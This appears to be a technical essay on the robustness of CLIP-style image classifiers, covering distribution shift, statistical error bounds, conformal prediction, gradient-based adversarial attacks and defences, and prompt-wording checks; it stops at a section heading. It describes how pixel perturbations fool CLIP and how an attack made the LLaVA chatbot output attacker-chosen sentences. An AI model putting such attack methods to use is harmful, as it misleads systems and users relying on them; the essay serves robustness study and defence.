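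CLIP can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate than a model trained on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, the ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet is almost 12 points more accurate than its CLIP counterpart. Effective robustness only describes how a model's accuracy compares with a trend, so someone choosing a classifier needs to know its accuracy on images like those it will classify.

The advantage also depends on using CLIP without fitting it to a particular dataset. When Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features on the ImageNet training photographs, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 percent. Average accuracy under shift fell slightly, including drops of 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet, and almost all the effective robustness disappeared. A user who adapts CLIP to one camera's pictures therefore cannot assume that the zero-shot results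 still apply.

### Training data and overlap

A drawing is unusual for a model trained on ImageNet photographs, but CLIP's 400 million web images include many drawings. Part of CLIP's apparent robustness may therefore arise because the shifted test sets differ less from its training data. Radford and colleagues reported a result consistent with this explanation. CLIP scored only 88 percent on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which is less than a simple linear classifier working on raw pixels. They searched the training data and found almost no images that resembled MNIST digits.

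Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared 83 CLIP models, some of them fine-tuned, with 127 ImageNet models. They split the ImageNet validation photographs by ten visual factors. The CLIP models were more robust than the ImageNet models on six factors, including colour, texture and small objects, but less robust on unusual poses and partly visible objects. CLIP models trained on LAION coped better with unusual shapes, while those trained on OpenAI's data coped better with unusual backgrounds and poses. The trend was the same for training sets of 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs, so adding data from the same source did not remove the models' weaknesses.

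The training data may also contain copies of test pictures, and the evidence on how much this matters conflicts. Radford and colleagues looked for near-duplicates in 35 test sets and found a median overlap of 2.2 percent, which rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. They could not check how many duplicates their detector missed among 400 million images, so their small figure isn't conclusive. Wang and colleagues conclude from their overlap analysis that overlap could explain at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shift. For a new application, the safest test pictures are ones taken after the model's training data was collected.

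### Current encoders

Newer models are considerably more accurate. *SigLIP 2* (2025) compares models of the same size (ViT-B/16, with 224 × 224-pixel images). The last row shows its largest model, with 384 × 384-pixel images.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 68.3 | 61.9 | 55.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 70.2 | 62.3 | 56.0 |
| MetaCLIP | 72.4 | 65.1 | 60.0 |
| DFN | 76.2 | 68.2 | 63.2 |
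| SigLIP | 76.2 | 69.5 | 70.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 78.2 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0 | 79.8 | 88.0 |

Accuracy has improved much more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but the drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 has hardly changed. It is 6.4 points for CLIP and 6.8 for SigLIP 2 at the same size. The largest model scores higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but the ObjectNet test uses a much shorter list of classes, which makes the task easier, so the higher score does not mean that the shift has become harmless.

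Sharma and Dutta (2026) report in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* that a base-size CLIP correctly classifies 48 percent of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, while the largest SigLIP model they tested correctly classifies 72.8 percent. The error rate falls from about 52 to 27 percent, which is still far too high for many uses.

### Backgrounds

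CLIP may recognise an object partly by its usual surroundings, a spurious cue that fails when the surroundings change. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 different settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. The accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 fell by 23.78 points on average. It barely fell for three classes but dropped by more than 50 points for three others. Some of the loss may come from the image editing rather than the new settings.

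Yet backgrounds cause few of the errors on ordinary test photographs. Agarwal and colleagues masked groups of image patches to find which regions influenced each prediction, then compared those regions with the object's outline. They attributed only 9.1 percent of CLIP's errors on ImageNet to the background, against 46.6 percent to confusion between similar classes. The two results are compatible because, if most photographs of a class have the usual background, relying on it seldom causes an error. Testing on such photographs therefore reveals little about how often CLIP fails on other backgrounds.

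### The fruit-colour test

In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether CLIP recognises fruit and vegetables in unusual colours. They started from a public collection with 37 classes and 10 standard test images per class. They combined the class names with nine colours to make 333 phrases such as "purple lemon", collected 20 web images for each phrase and removed irrelevant results by hand. The resulting set has 6,050 images.

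| Prompts | Standard test set | Colour variants |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 81.02% | 51.25% |
| With attribute prompts | 85.63% | 55.09% |

CLIP often chose a class that matched the colour, such as "lemon" for a yellow eggplant. The attribute prompts add descriptive words that Gare and colleagues select from a large pool by comparing the words with images. These prompts raise accuracy by about 4 points on the colour variants and by slightly more on the standard set, so the gap between the two sets remains about 30 points.

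Gare and colleagues attribute the whole drop to colour, but their test does not establish this, because the colour-variant set also contains drawings and artificially coloured fruit, and its pictures come from a different source. The standard set has only about 370 images, so sampling error alone could move a score of 81 percent by 4 points either way. That is far less than 30 points, so there is little doubt that accuracy fell sharply. A more serious limitation is that they tested only CLIP-RN50, one of the weakest of the original CLIP models, so their result does not show how much accuracy SigLIP 2 would lose on the same pictures.

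### Confidence under shift

A user might accept a less accurate classifier if its probabilities showed when it was likely to be wrong. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that, for example, 90 percent of the answers it gives a probability of 90 percent are correct. Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models are not consistently better calibrated than other ImageNet classifiers, and that calibration depends on the source and amount of training data. After temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant fitted on labelled pictures, CLIP was reasonably well calibrated on the shifted sets too. But this was measured on particular test sets and is not guaranteed to hold on others. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* that CLIP can even become more confident as worst-case pixel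 changes lower its accuracy.

### What a test set guarantees

Suppose a classifier makes no errors on n independent test pictures. If its true error rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^n. To find the largest error rate compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence, set this probability to 0.05:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For n = 300, this gives p = 0.99 percent, so the user can state with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. With three errors in 300, a similar calculation gives a bound of 2.6 percent. A bound of 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 pictures without an error.

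The bound applies to the average over all classes. If the 300 pictures cover ten classes with 30 pictures each, the bound for any single class rises to 9.5 percent. The bound also requires independent pictures, and 300 consecutive frames of one parked truck are closer to one test than to 300.

Choosing prompts using the test pictures also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a user tries 80 prompt templates and keeps one that makes no errors on the 300 pictures. Allowing for that choice means solving 80(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which raises the bound on the error rate p to 2.4 percent. Published CLIP results have a similar weakness, since Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked performance on full validation sets while developing the model. Using a separate set of pictures for the final test avoids the problem.

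The bound no longer applies under distribution shift, because the calculation assumes that the error rate p is the same for the test pictures and the pictures in use. If the test pictures were taken in daylight and the camera is then used at night, the daylight test puts no limit on the error rate at night.

### From the old error rate to the new one

A guarantee can survive a shift if the user can limit how large the shift is. Let P be the distribution of pictures and their true labels in the test conditions, and Q the distribution in use. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of labelled pictures:

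TV(P, Q) = max over sets S of |P(S) − Q(S)|.

Let A be the set of all labelled pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The old error rate e_P is P(A) and the new one e_Q is Q(A). Since A is one of the sets over which the maximum runs, the two error rates differ by at most the total variation distance:

e_Q ≤ e_P + TV(P, Q).

With an old error rate of 2 percent and a distance of 0.05, the new error rate is at most 7 percent. This limit holds for every classifier, including CLIP, and requires no analysis of the image encoder. It can also be combined with the test-set bound. If the classifier makes no errors on 300 pictures and the distance is 0.05, the new error rate is below about 6 percent at 95 percent confidence.

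The distance is easy to limit when a known share of the pictures still comes from the old conditions. If that share is 95 percent, the distance is at most 0.05, whatever the other 5 percent show. If the classifier misclassifies 2 percent of the pictures from the old conditions and all of the others, its error rate is 0.95 × 2 + 5 = 6.9 percent, so the bound of 7 percent is nearly exact.

Most natural shifts change every picture, and the total variation distance is then usually close to its maximum of 1. For example, a new camera might have one dead pixel that is always black, where the old camera's pixel was almost never black. Pictures with that pixel black then have a probability of almost 0 under P and 1 under Q, so the distance is almost 1. The bound then allows any error rate, although one dead pixel would probably make no difference to CLIP. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) reject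 total variation for this reason in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*.

Even when the distance is small, it is hard to prove this from samples of pictures. A user could train a detector to distinguish old pictures from new ones, but its accuracy gives only a lower limit on the distance. If it is right 52.5 percent of the time on equal numbers of each, the distance is at least 2 × 0.525 − 1 = 0.05. The error bound needs an upper limit, and a better detector might be right 90 percent of the time, which would put the distance at 0.8 or more.

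Comparing only the pairs of predicted and true classes would make the distance much easier to estimate, and the bound would still hold, because these pairs determine the error rate. But this would not help in practice, because estimating that distance takes labelled pictures from the new conditions, and a user who has those can count the errors directly.

### Certificates for families of distributions

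Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance instead. If p and q are the probability densities of P and Q, it is

H(P, Q) = √( ½ ∫ (√p − √q)² ),

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Their method treats √p and √q as vectors of length one, whose inner product is 1 − H². A limit on H limits the angle between the two vectors, and therefore how much the error rate can change. For every Q within a distance ρ of P, their bound on the error rate can be rearranged as

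e_Q ≤ ( √(e_P(1 − s)) + √(s(1 − e_P)) )², where s = ρ²(2 − ρ²),

provided that ρ² ≤ 1 − √e_P.

Replacing 5 percent of the pictures with entirely different ones gives ρ ≈ 0.159 and s = 0.05. With an old error rate of 2 percent, the bound is 12.9 percent. This bound is looser than the 6.9 percent above because it covers every distribution at that Hellinger distance, including those that make the difficult pictures more common. A user who knew only the Hellinger distance and converted it to total variation would get a bound of about 24 percent.

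The Hellinger distance is easy to calculate when only the class frequencies change. Suppose trucks and vans were equally common in the test set, but trucks make up 80 percent of the pictures in use. Then ρ ≈ 0.227, and an error rate of 2 percent on the test set gives an upper bound of 20 percent in use. A direct calculation gives a much tighter bound by using the fact that the pictures within each class look the same as before. The error rate on trucks was at most 4 percent, because trucks were half the test set, so the new error rate is at most 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 percent. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate is too cautious when the user knows what kind of shift to expect.

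Weber and colleagues computed certificates for ImageNet with an EfficientNet-B7 classifier at 99 percent confidence. The method needs only the classifier's results on a test sample, so it would apply to CLIP without modification. But for changes in the pictures themselves, the user still has to know the distance, and Weber and colleagues call estimating it from data "largely an open problem".

Kumar and colleagues measure a shift by the average size of the change to a picture, known as the Wasserstein distance. This suits changes that affect every picture slightly. They describe a colour change by three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and multiply each colour by 2 raised to its number before rescaling the brightness. The size of the change is the length of this list of three numbers. Their classifier applies a random colour change to each picture before classifying it. If the random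 numbers have standard deviation σ and the average shift has size ε, accuracy falls by at most

erf( ε / (2√2 σ) ),

where erf is the error function from statistics. The reason is that slightly different pictures, after a large random colour change, give nearly the same distribution of inputs to the classifier. For σ = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, accuracy falls by at most 10 points. An ε of 0.2 could mean that every picture has its red multiplied by 1.15, or that one picture in five has its red doubled.

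For changes of hue, Kumar and colleagues use random changes that cover all hues equally, so the guaranteed accuracy does not depend on the size of the shift. Their experiments use a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the certificates hold at 99.9 percent confidence. The theorem makes no assumption about the classifier, so it also applies to CLIP, but the guarantee is for CLIP with randomised inputs, which may be much less accurate than CLIP normally is because colour often helps to identify an object.

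These certificates cover only shifts that the chosen formula can produce. The three numbers adjust the colours of the whole photograph, and no setting of them turns a picture of a purple eggplant into the fruit-colour test's picture of a yellow one. The distance between the two pictures is therefore infinite, and the certificate does not apply. Kumar and colleagues leave weather and similar changes to future work.

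### Conformal prediction

Instead of one label with an uncertain error rate, a classifier can return a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. This is conformal prediction. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, apply it to CLIP as follows:

1. Collect n labelled pictures that played no part in training, called the calibration set.
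2. Give each picture a score that is high when the model finds the true label unlikely. The simplest score is 1 minus the probability of the true label.
3. Choose the acceptable miss rate α. Calculate (n + 1)(1 − α), round it up to a whole number k, and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold.
4. For a new picture, calculate the score of every label and return all labels at or below the threshold.

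With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. The guarantee assumes that the new picture and the calibration pictures are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 pictures is equally likely. The score of the new picture's true label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and the label is in the set for at least 90 of those ranks. This argument holds even if CLIP is inaccurate, though a less accurate model produces larger sets.

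Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues tested this on 15 datasets, including ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. They calibrated on half of each dataset and tested on the other half, so the two halves were exchangeable. With a coverage target of 90 percent, CLIP ViT-B/16's label sets contained the true label 89.9 percent of the time and had 5.5 labels on average. With a target of 95 percent, the average set had 10.2 labels. An alternative score, APS, adds up the probabilities of all labels at least as likely as the true one. It reached the same coverage with sets that averaged 9.9 and 16.9 labels.

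Sharma and Dutta calibrated three models on ImageNet photographs and tested them on other datasets to see what happens when calibration and test data differ. Their target was 90 percent coverage, where coverage is the percentage of pictures whose prediction set contains the true label. The table gives the coverage they measured with the APS score.

| Test set | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
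| ImageNetV2 | 88.8 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 86.1 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 90.1 | 87.5 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 81.7 | 64.9 | 73.9 |

Except on ImageNet-A, average coverage stays fairly close to the target, partly because the sets grow. On ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP's sets contain 26.7 labels on average, compared with 11.5 on ImageNet. With the simpler score, which gives smaller sets, coverage on ImageNet-A falls to between 29 and 45 percent.

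Coverage also varies widely between classes, which the average does not show. On ImageNet-Sketch, each of the three models had at least one class whose prediction sets never contained the true label, and 10 to 12 percent of classes had coverage below 70 percent. If true coverage were 90 percent for every class, almost none would fall that low by chance with 50 drawings per class. Larger models did not solve this, as the largest SigLIP model still had 11 percent of classes below 70 percent.

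The user cannot easily identify the weak classes in advance. Sharma and Dutta checked whether a class's accuracy, confidence or coverage on ImageNet photographs predicted its coverage on drawings, and found correlations of only 0.06 to 0.19. Raising the coverage target to 99.9 percent lifted coverage for CLIP's worst class to only 31 percent, and each set then contained an average of 453 of the 1,000 labels. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues' method, which uses unlabelled pictures from the new conditions, brought CLIP's average coverage on drawings back to 89.8 percent, but coverage for the worst class stayed at zero.

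One option that needs no new labels is to refer uncertain pictures to a person. When Sharma and Dutta kept only pictures with at most five labels in the set, coverage on those pictures was 88 to 90 percent, and they made up 47 to 74 percent of the drawings, depending on the model. The measured coverage again comes with no guarantee, because selecting pictures by set size changes the distribution.

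Calibrating each class separately on labelled drawings raised CLIP's coverage for the worst class to 75 percent, with an average of 39 labels per set. This method also requires many labelled drawings. By the formula in step 3, a class with fewer than nine calibration pictures has no finite threshold at α = 0.1 and must be included in every set. With 15 drawings per class, or 15,000 in total, coverage for the worst class reached only about 53 percent.

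## Searching for counterexamples among images and prompts

CLIP might mislabel a picture almost identical to one it labels correctly, and counting its errors on sample photographs cannot rule this out. A program can search for such a picture by calculating how the margin changes with each pixel.

### Following the gradient

Let x be a picture of class y, and let f(x) be its embedding, rescaled to length one. The program looks for a change δ to the pixel values that makes the margin

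g(δ) = ⟨f(x + δ), u_y⟩ − max over c ≠ y of ⟨f(x + δ), u_c⟩

negative, while no pixel value changes by more than ε. It starts from zero or from a small random change and repeats this step:

δ ← clip( δ − η · sign(∇g(δ)), −ε, ε )

The gradient ∇g gives the rate at which the margin changes with each pixel value. Each step moves every value by η in the direction that lowers the margin, and clipping resets any value beyond the limit to the limit. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Most published attacks lower the probability of the true class instead of the margin, with much the same effect.

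*Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* (Fort, January 2021) describes a gradient search on CIFAR-10, carried out a week after OpenAI presented CLIP. With bare class names as prompts, CLIP labelled 87.37 percent of the unaltered pictures correctly. Fort then picked a wrong class for a picture and altered it by following the gradient towards that class. The probability of the wrong class typically rose above 90 percent in fewer than 100 steps, and the picture still looked like the original.

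The altered pictures also fooled CLIP when Fort changed the class names. With a list of near-synonyms, CLIP classified an airplane picture altered towards "frog" as "toad". With a list of descriptions, it classified another airplane picture, altered towards "deer", as "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". The effect was much weaker with such vague descriptions, and Fort gives only examples, without success rates. Still, the examples suggest that the search moves the embedding towards a concept, so rewording the prompts is not a reliable fix.

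### Matching the embedding of another picture

A search can also do without class names. Salman, Shams and colleagues (2024), in *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models*, choose a target photograph x_t and alter a different picture x until the two embeddings match. They minimise

L(δ) = ½ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x_t)‖²,

whose gradient is Jᵀ( f(x + δ) − f(x_t) ). The Jacobian J is a table of how each entry of the embedding responds to each pixel value.

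Salman and colleagues tested ImageBind, which takes its image and text encoders from OpenCLIP, on Imagenette, a set of 13,394 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. ImageBind labelled all but 83 of them correctly (99.38 percent). For each class, they averaged the photographs' embeddings and chose the photograph closest to that average as the target, so every target was an embedding that a real image produces. They then altered each of the 13,394 photographs nine times, once towards each of the other classes.

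All 120,546 searches succeeded. ImageBind gave the altered pictures the target's class, so its accuracy on them was 0 percent, although people could not tell the altered pictures from the originals. In a typical run, the cosine similarity between the altered picture and the target reached 0.98, while the average change to a pixel value stayed below 0.03. The method also worked on street scenes, where altered pictures of a stop sign, an intersection, a bridge, a building and a tunnel were all classified as a "speed limit 70" sign.

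The 0 percent figure applies to images that a search constructed, so it does not estimate how often a camera would produce such images. Salman and colleagues also set no limit on the change to any single pixel. With a limit of 2/255, Schlarmann and colleagues still reduced the ImageNet accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP from 74.9 percent to 0.0 percent.

A cosine of 0.98 corresponds to a distance of 0.20. Two photographs of the same ImageNet class are typically about 0.77 apart in CLIP, so an altered image of a parachute can be closer to the target photograph of a fish than another photograph of the same kind of fish is. A ball of embeddings wide enough to contain most photographs of that kind of fish may therefore contain pictures of parachutes too. Casadio and colleagues met the same problem with sentences.

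The result also limits certification, because no sound method can certify a picture's label for changes of up to 2/255 if a counterexample exists within that range. Unmodified CLIP has such counterexamples for nearly every picture, so better proof techniques would not help at that size, and a certificate needs either a smaller region or a different classifier.

A linear approximation helps to explain how such small changes can have such large effects. ImageBind's Jacobian has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns. To a first approximation, at least 149,504 independent directions of change therefore leave the embedding where it is, and a few of the remaining directions move it quickly. Suppose someone adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The difference between the scores of classes c and c' then varies with standard deviation

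σ ‖Jᵀ(u_c − u_c')‖.

The noise as a whole has length σ√150,528, or about 388σ. A change of the same length in the worst direction would move the difference 388 times as far as the noise does. This fits what Salman and colleagues observed when they took one photograph from each class and made 100 noisy copies of it. ImageBind labelled every copy correctly, even though the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, ten times the average change in the matched pictures.

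The matched pictures were much more fragile. In one set of examples, noise of 0.02 left the wrong label in place, but noise of 0.03 restored the true one in most cases. Salman and colleagues used this to build a detector that adds noise to a picture and flags it if the label changes. On Imagenette it separated altered from original pictures with 100 percent accuracy for noise levels from 0.04 to 0.3. But these pictures were not made to evade the detector, and someone who knew about it could search for pictures that keep their wrong label when noise is added.

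### Retraining the encoder on counterexamples

The older defence runs the search during training. Mao and colleagues introduced this for CLIP with a method called TeCoA. At each training step, a short search alters ImageNet pictures to raise the classification loss, and training then adjusts the image encoder to lower the loss on those pictures. The encoder adapts to ImageNet's class names and becomes less accurate on other tasks.

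Schlarmann and colleagues' method, FARE, uses no class names. It minimises

max over ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x') − φ_0(x)‖²,

where φ_0 is the original encoder, φ the retrained one, and the limit means that no pixel value differs by more than ε. The retrained encoder should thus give every altered picture nearly the embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. The table shows Schlarmann and colleagues' average accuracy on 13 datasets that played no part in the retraining. The number after each method is the limit used in training.

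| Encoder | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

The retraining works, and it takes about 0.2 percent of the computation of CLIP's original training. But it makes the encoder less accurate on unaltered images, especially those unlike ImageNet photographs. With FARE at 4/255, accuracy fell from 62.6 to 18.3 percent on satellite images and from 87.9 to 80.2 percent on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R. The retraining could therefore leave a user worried about natural distribution shift worse off.

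The protection also weakens quickly when attacks exceed the limit used in training. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, retrained CLIP with both methods at a limit of 1/255 and tested it on 16 datasets. Under attacks limited to 1/255, accuracy was 26.5 percent for TeCoA and 20.0 percent for FARE. When the attack limit was raised to 4/255, accuracy fell to 6.5 and 1.5 percent.

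### Defences that act on each picture

Most of the newer methods don't change CLIP's training but process each picture when it arrives. Xing and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to an attacked picture hardly moves its embedding, whereas an ordinary picture's embedding moves more. Their defence tests for this stability and, if it finds it, alters the picture again to push the embedding away from its current position. Over the 16 datasets, this raised CLIP's accuracy after an attack of 1/255 from 2.7 to 39.2 percent, while accuracy without an attack fell only from 61.5 to 59.8 percent. At 4/255, accuracy with the defence was 20.6 percent after an attack and 56.0 percent without one.

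These results look better than those of the retrained encoders, but the attacks differed. Xing and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the weights of the deployed model but not what the user does to the picture afterwards. They therefore tested their defence with attacks on undefended CLIP, whereas the attacks on the retrained encoders targeted the complete classifier.

Several later papers use the same kind of test. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) compares how far an embedding moves under weak and strong noise to decide how strongly to correct it. Malik and colleagues averaged accuracy over 12 datasets and tested all the test-time defences with 10-step attacks computed on undefended CLIP. In the table, TTC is Xing and colleagues' method. MAC, from *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026), is a related method that works on several altered copies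 of the picture.

| Defence | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TTC | 62.6% | 32.4% | 23.3% | 9.7% | 5.5% |
| MAC | 66.1% | 23.7% | 33.3% | 19.0% | 8.8% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 59.9% | 59.8% |

The figures in two rows cannot all be worst-case accuracies. Every picture within 1/255 of the original is also within 4/255, so raising the limit can only add counterexamples. Yet between these limits, ReACT-CLIP's accuracy rises from 58.5 to 61.0 percent and MAC's by almost ten points. Apart from small effects of the random noise in these defences, the searches at 4/255 must have missed counterexamples that the searches at 1/255 found. ReACT-CLIP's true worst-case accuracy at 16/255 is therefore at most about 58.5 percent, and it could be far lower.

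Malik and colleagues' detector flagged 93.2 percent of the pictures attacked at 1/255 and more than 99.7 percent of those attacked at higher limits, while letting 95.4 percent of ordinary pictures through. They attribute the higher detection rate to larger alterations being easier to detect. The detector is useful against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but one who does could include its score in the search and look for a mislabelled picture that stays below the threshold.

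In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) detect attacks by editing one layer of the image encoder so that the internal changes typical of an attack produce a strong, measurable signal. Over 16 datasets, accuracy after 10-step attacks limited to 1/255 rose from 1.0 to 52.3 percent. They tuned the signal on images made with the same type of attack at the same limit, so this result is weak evidence about other types of attack.

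### Attacks computed through the defence

Kim and Um report both kinds of test for MAC. On ten datasets, its accuracy fell from 58.7 percent without an attack to 45.2 percent under 100-step attacks of size 4/255 computed on undefended CLIP. It fell to 17.5 percent when the attacker had full knowledge of MAC and computed the gradient through the whole defence. Under that second attack, accuracy was 2.4 percent with Xing and colleagues' method and 36.2 percent with R-TPT, a defence that adjusts the prompts for each picture. Because the attack was built for MAC, R-TPT's higher score does not show that it is the strongest of the three.

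The largest correction concerns CLIPure, Zhang and colleagues' method. It "purifies" an image embedding before comparing it with the class prompts, by moving it towards the text embedding of "a photo of a.", a prompt without a class name. The paper's abstract reports 91.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of 8/255, compared with 71.7 percent for earlier defences. An appendix now attributes the 91.1 percent figure to a programming error. The software did not calculate the gradient through the purification steps, so the attack had no usable information about how those steps affected the result.

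Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that lower the score of the true class. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so the missing gradient did not matter. Accuracy fell to 3.32 percent.

The algebra of the purification step shows why it gave so little protection. The gradient of the cosine between an embedding z and the blank prompt's embedding b is a combination of z and b. After any number of steps, the result is therefore αz + βb for some numbers α and β, and class c gets the score

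α⟨z, u_c⟩ + β⟨b, u_c⟩.

If α is positive, the purification keeps the ranking that the attack produced, except for an offset that depends on how close each class prompt is to the blank prompt. Only this offset can recover the true class. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, the embedding returned close to its starting direction after ten steps, which also explains why accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed high.

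A second version of CLIPure uses a generative model to move the embedding. When Square Attack was run at 8/255 with the defence in place, average accuracy on 13 datasets was about 60 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for undefended CLIP. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced the part that is hard to differentiate with a simple approximation and followed the resulting gradient, accuracy fell to 0.1 percent.

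In the original results on a dataset of car photographs, this version of CLIPure was more accurate at 4/255 than at 2/255, the same kind of impossibility as in the ReACT-CLIP table. Zhang and colleagues first blamed randomness and now mainly blame the missing gradient. A user can look for this warning sign in any published table without running an experiment.

Malik and colleagues argue that attacks on undefended CLIP are realistic because an attacker may have the public model but not know how the user has protected it. That may be reasonable for some systems, but it does not help with a specification that covers every picture within ε of the original, because a counterexample violates that specification even if nobody knows how to find it.

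### Why a failed search proves nothing

Within 4/255 of a picture, each pixel value has up to nine possible settings. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, three per pixel, so the region holds up to 9^150,528, or about 10^143,640, pictures. A 100-step search evaluates about 100 of them. Using the gradient makes the search far more effective than random testing, but the gradient only indicates how the margin changes close to the current picture. The search can stop where every small step raises the margin, even though a counterexample exists elsewhere in the region.

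A longer search can find failures that a shorter one misses. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA, a chatbot that processes pictures with CLIP's image encoder, to make it output a sentence of their choice. They tried six sentences on 25 pictures each. With 10,000 steps and a limit of 2/255, they succeeded all 150 times. With 500 steps, the attack succeeded much less often, so a tester who stopped there would have greatly overestimated the system's safety.

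Accuracy after a search is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower bound:

certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy after a search

For FARE at 4/255, the search result of 32.4 percent means that the true figure is between 0 and 32.4 percent. Another search could lower the upper bound, but only a proof, such as one that yields a certified radius, could raise the lower bound.

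As in the truck example, a proven upper limit on how far the embedding can move would certify the label of any picture with a large enough margin. FARE's training is designed to keep this movement small, but it measures the movement with a ten-step search. The search finds one altered picture and how far its embedding moved, which gives only a lower limit on the maximum and so can't certify the label.

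Random testing cannot replace the proof either. If 300 random pictures from the region all keep the right label, then by the test-set formula the classifier could still mislabel about 1 percent of the region, or 10^143,638 of its 10^143,640 pictures.

### Wording and spelling

The class prompts are inputs too, and changing them can change the label of an unaltered picture. Marwood and colleagues' highest average cosine between wordings for one class was 0.88, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.49 between two text vectors. In 768 dimensions, a difference of that length has a typical component of about 0.018 along a random direction, which is larger than the median margin of 0.005 that Ren and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100. This estimate is rough because image embeddings do not lie in random directions, but it suggests that rewording the prompt for just one class could easily change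 which class scores highest. If the user applies the same new template to all classes, the scores tend to shift together and part of the effect cancels.

Unlike the pictures within a pixel limit, the wordings on a user's list are few enough to check completely. Suppose the user accepts 80 wordings for each of ten classes and allows any combination. There are 80^10, or about 10^19, possible sets of prompts, but the check needs only 800 inner products per picture. Let W_c be the set of text embeddings for class c. The label c is the same for every combination exactly when

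min over u in W_c of ⟨z, u⟩ > max over c' ≠ c and v in W_c' of ⟨z, v⟩.

This is a certificate for that picture and that list of wordings. If the condition fails, the two wordings that violate it are a counterexample that a person can read.

Spelling matters when users type the text themselves, as in an image search. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP's text encoder on AG-News, a collection of news texts sorted by topic. When an attack could change one character in each text, accuracy was 44.5 percent. They retrained the text encoder with a method modelled on FARE, so that a misspelt sentence gets nearly the same embedding as the original. To find a harmful misspelling quickly, the training tries a blank at 50 random positions, keeps the most damaging position, and tries 50 random characters there. Retraining raised accuracy under attack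 to 63.3 percent.

Changing a single character can also turn one word into another, such as "van" into "can", and an encoder trained to ignore that difference loses information it needs. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed such changes in training, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images fell from 74.7 to 65.5 percent. They avoided most of this loss by excluding changes that produce another English word. The input region of a specification should also exclude these changes, because "a photo of a can" is one character away from "a photo of a van" and should get a different embedding.

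For a short prompt, a program can try every single-character change instead of searching. "A photo of a truck" has 18 characters. With 26 letters and the space, there are 468 ways to replace a character, at most 513 ways to insert one and 18 ways to delete one. If a picture's label stays the same for all of these roughly 1,000 prompts, the check proves that no such change to the prompt can alter that picture's label.

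## Solving for counterexamples in embedding space

A search over embeddings can cover a whole region, whereas a gradient search tests only a few hundred of the possible images. This works because the last step of a zero-shot classifier consists of linear inequalities, and linear programming software either finds a vector that satisfies a given set of linear inequalities or proves that none exists. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) used such software to check whether CLIP's labels agree with its recognition of parts and properties, such as the wheels of a truck.

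### Con_spec and concept directions

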